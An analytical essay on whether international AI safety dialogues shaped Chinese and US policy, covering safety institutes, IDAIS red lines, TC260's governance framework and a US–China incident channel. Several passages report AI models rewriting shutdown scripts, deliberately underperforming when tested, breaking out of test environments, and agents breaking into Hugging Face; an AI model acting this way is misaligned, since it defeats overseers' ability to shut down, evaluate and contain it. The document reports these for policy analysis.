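The British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, so the summit's discussions cannot have given them the idea. Singer and colleagues note that the British institute also had a predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The summit may still have influenced both institutes by giving the governments a deadline and a reason to have something to announce.

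The evidence is better for the institutes that followed. Six months after Bletchley, the leaders of the governments that had discussed testing there called for a network of institutes, and by the Paris summit in February 2025, ten jurisdictions had an institute. Singer and colleagues trace the institutes, including the Chinese counterpart, back to Bletchley. AI models were improving so quickly that governments would probably have started testing them somewhere anyway, but that doesn't explain why so many created similar bodies within 15 months and then joined them together, so Bletchley's part in the spread of the institutes is well supported.

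So is its part in the International AI Safety Report, since the summit's own record includes the plan for it.

Research funding has been less secure than the institutions. Of the $11 million promised when the network first met, $3.8 million was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has since largely dismantled. The American institute's founding director resigned soon after Trump took office, but the institute and the network have both survived under new names.

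### IDAIS and China's safety association

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere, launched in February 2025, after three IDAIS meetings. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who were all prominent in founding CnAISDA, had signed IDAIS statements. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and Xue's institute at Tsinghua University hosted the launch event in Paris.

CnAISDA's founders also used IDAIS language. In their launch document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, the call for red lines resembles the Beijing statement of March 2024, and the call for early-warning thresholds resembles the Venice statement of that September. The founders also cited "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" as a sign that countries wanted to cooperate. This could refer to the IDAIS statements, but also to the Manhattan Declaration of September 2024, which Bengio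 and three Chinese experts signed.

The Chinese version of the document differs slightly. It calls for *further* consensus on red lines, which implies that some already existed. But it asks only for early warning about dangerous systems and does not mention thresholds, so the influence of Venice is easier to see in the English version.

There is good evidence that IDAIS influenced the association's language, but it is only plausible that it influenced the decision to create the association. Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s, and they became interested in having their own institute after Britain and the United States created theirs. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. An official publicly confirmed that backing in July 2025, but his statement did not settle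 where the idea had come from.

### The red lines and China's AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a better place to look for influence on Chinese policy. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new edition every September since 2024 under the guidance of the national internet regulator. The framework classifies AI risks and matches them with technical and administrative measures.

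The framework is voluntary for companies, but it can lead to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that within four months of the first edition, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after the second edition came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard that would grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

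The treatment of loss of control has changed with each edition.

| | First edition, 2024 | Second edition, 2025 | Third edition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might happen | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same, perhaps after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities and broken out of tests |
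| Guiding principle | None specifically on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same, with a call for laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response |
| Measures | Few aimed at frontier risks | Emergency "circuit breakers" and human control of final decisions | A separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents |

The first edition said only that AI escaping human control could not be ruled out, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second edition, a year later, also called for developers to keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the second edition's most important changes.

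TC260 could now cite actual events in the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that deliberately performed badly when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two months earlier.

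The scientists' red lines came six months before the first edition. Over the three editions, the drafters have mentioned dangers that correspond to all five red lines: self-replication or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. TC260 published the first edition the day after the Venice meeting ended, so only the two meetings before September 2024 could have influenced it.

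But the scientists wrote that no AI system should ever do these things, whereas TC260 lists them as risks for developers and regulators to manage. There is also little sign that the same people were involved. Sheehan and Singer report that leading laboratories, universities and companies helped with the second edition. For the third, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a cyberspace research institute and a technical centre belonging to the regulator. Neither account mentions IDAIS. Xinhua says that TC260 issued the first two editions to implement President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative.

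Some of the wording in the third edition comes from the Communist Party's leaders. The official summary of an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, includes a call for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". TC260 repeats that list almost exactly and adds laws and regulations. The demand that AI remain under human control is older than IDAIS. It appeared in the ethical norms that an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan published in 2021.

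Scientists may still have influenced the leaders whom TC260 was copying. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo that April, warned three months later that AI systems might escape control by repeatedly improving themselves, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA, several of whom took part in IDAIS, may also have influenced the leadership. The red lines could therefore have reached the framework through the leadership, even if the drafters never consulted them.

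Chinese policy has also moved less steadily than the three editions suggest. In April 2025, a national standard on generative AI left out deception and biological weapons, which an earlier TC260 document had mentioned. *AI Safety in China* reported that TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, published a week after the second edition, did not explicitly address frontier risks either. The red lines could plausibly have influenced the framework, but the party's own policy and the behaviour of new models explain most of the changes at least as well.

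### Zhang Ya-Qin's claim

Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the four IDAIS founders, said after the Venice meeting that the IDAIS statements had become "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, as they wrote policies and regulations. The announcement that quotes him, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, does not name a policy or any other government.

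Public sources outside IDAIS only partly support him. Participants had access to Chinese leaders. Xue advises China's cabinet, Xi has publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter, and the scientists presented their statements to senior officials in Beijing and later in Shanghai. But this access does not show that officials used what they heard. The published documents closest to the red lines are the framework and the statement that ministers agreed to in Seoul. The ministers did not cite IDAIS, and Xinhua traces the framework to Xi's initiative. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of the framework's second edition, found that many academic debates about AI governance in China seemed to have little effect on policy.

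It is plausible that Chinese officials consulted the statements, perhaps as one source among many. Zhang's claim about "many governments" is unsupported, though he may know of private evidence, and drafting records or an official's testimony could still prove him right. Historians of Pugwash have the same difficulty tracing its influence on the Soviet leadership.

### The Venice proposal and the incident channel

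In September 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed that national authorities report AI incidents to each other and prepare joint emergency plans. Two years later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to create an incident channel. Apart from the order of events, there is little evidence that the scientists' proposal led to this agreement.

The negotiators were trade officials and a Treasury secretary, none of whom was known for taking part in IDAIS. The announcements share only the ordinary word "incident" with the Venice text. The scientists wanted safety authorities from many countries to work together, with registers of models and agreed tripwires, whereas the channel connects two governments and has no published rules. According to EconoTimes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said President Trump had directed the dialogue.

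Events in 2026 offer a stronger explanation. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a preview of the May summit in Beijing, linked Mythos, a powerful new model from the American developer Anthropic, to AI safety's sudden return to the agenda. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment. Both governments now had examples of American and Chinese AI escaping its limits.

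In May, before the Hugging Face break-in, Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, so the break-in cannot have prompted them. It may explain why the Americans proposed an incident channel in September. Chinese officials were also worried. A week before the talks, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

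AI companies also wanted faster warnings. On 23 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international rules and ways to report incidents, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Bessent had made his proposal three days earlier, so their speeches did not prompt it, though the companies may have argued for the idea in private.

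If private experts did influence the channel, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying leads, is a more obvious candidate than IDAIS. The center has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks, and in 2024 it published a glossary of AI terms with one of these, the Brookings Institution. On 12 May 2026, just before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the center's deputy director, Xiao Qian, warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, as *AI Safety in China* reported. In November, Bessent likewise said that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings. The similarity may reflect the center's influence, although governments have set up hotlines for this purpose since the Cold War, and the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares the channel to a nuclear hotline.

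The scientists recognised the need for such warnings early, but the claim that their proposal led to the channel is unsupported. AI incidents are a plausible explanation and fit the dates better. Neither government has published an account of how it decided.

### The West Bund Dialogue and its possible products

The founders of the West Bund Dialogue promised to share standards, tools and model cases, so their network could have had an effect even without holding a public session.

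One is a working report on AI safety as a global public good, dated 5 July 2024. According to Singer and colleagues, Xue Lan led the drafting and several Chinese institutions published it. The website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's school of public affairs hosts both the report and the Dialogue's founding leaflet. In their principle on responsibility, the founders also call for more people to help build global public goods for AI safety. The two documents may well have come from the same circle of scholars. But Singer and colleagues do not connect the report with the Dialogue, and the scholars must have written it before the network had done any work.

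This report might also complicate the usual account, in which ideas enter China from abroad. The Chinese text that the IDAIS scientists issued at Ditchley did not use the economists' term for a public good. Their Venice text did, two months after Xue and his colleagues had used the term in Shanghai. Xue took part in the Venice meeting, so he may have brought the Chinese wording with him.

Another possible effect is the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, which local government departments established on 8 July 2024, days after the leaflet appeared. The partners were a city centre that tests and certifies information security and a research centre at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a lead founder of the Dialogue. *AI Safety in China* does not mention the Dialogue playing any part, and local officials would have needed more than a few days to prepare a new laboratory.

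The last candidate is TC260's framework, which, like the Dialogue's charter, includes "agile governance" among its principles. Huawei, another founder, helped with the second edition. But Xue was publicly recommending agile governance in the week the Dialogue began, and TC260 could have approached Huawei without a network.

The evidence therefore does not show that the West Bund Dialogue has affected any standard, tool or body. Its founders have clearly influenced AI governance in China, but they seem to have done so through their own institutions.

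### The sceptics and the best evidence against them

Many people doubt that the forums have achieved anything important. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that neither the United States nor China agreed in September to slow AI development. Several American AI leaders had called for a slowdown that month, but China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. After the summit he said he still intended to outpace China.

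China's safety documents show a similar order of priorities. The third edition of TC260's framework makes promoting AI innovation the first task and lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's leaders gave more weight to development than to risk in both their statements and their actions.

Sceptics also point out that the forums cannot punish a company that breaks a promise or a government that ignores a statement. Asia Society was more concerned about whether anyone could carry out the work, and warned that a US–China agreement without capable agencies behind it would produce "a channel rather than a process". In mid-November, EconoTimes still could not find out who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

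Some also suspect that governments and companies attend mainly for the sake of their reputations. Roytburg noticed that Xi's remark in Washington about human control closely resembled what Bengio and others had told the Security Council the day before. She thought this helped Beijing look like the responsible party. She was equally wary of the American companies, because only a few rich developers could easily afford the extensive testing those companies recommended.

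Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, gave the Council an example of this conflict of interests. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model. He considered the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. At the same meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, asked for stricter controls.

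The best evidence against the sceptics is the work that began at or soon after Bletchley. The International AI Safety Report has outlasted the summit by three years, with help from Chinese experts including Zeng Yi, who sat on the advisory panel for the first full edition, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who was a senior adviser. The safety institutes have run three joint tests and published guidance that any country can use. None of this work binds developers, but a government that can test a model no longer has to rely entirely on what the developer says about it.

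Voluntary promises have also spread between countries. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the Seoul commitments in 2025. Singer and colleagues regard the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024 as a domestic version of the same idea. Seoul plausibly influenced these commitments, since they came seven months later and are similar in content, though Chinese companies and officials also had their own reasons to want them. But few companies in China or elsewhere have fully kept their promises, which supports the sceptics' point about enforcement.

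China has begun to write more specific rules about loss of control. In May 2026, its internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. No evidence ties the guidelines directly to a dialogue, but they show that concern about control in China is no longer limited to speeches.

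Concern for reputation can also help safety. The Chinese government probably backed CnAISDA to gain a place in international discussions, but doing so also gave a platform to scientists worried about catastrophic risks. This motive may fail, however, once safety requires large sacrifices.

As sceptics say, the forums have not slowed the competition between the United States and China, but most of the forums were not designed to. An incident channel is useful because both countries expect to go on building more powerful systems. Abiri suggested in his Caixin commentary that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would affect the companies directly, which nothing in the US–China dialogue has yet done.
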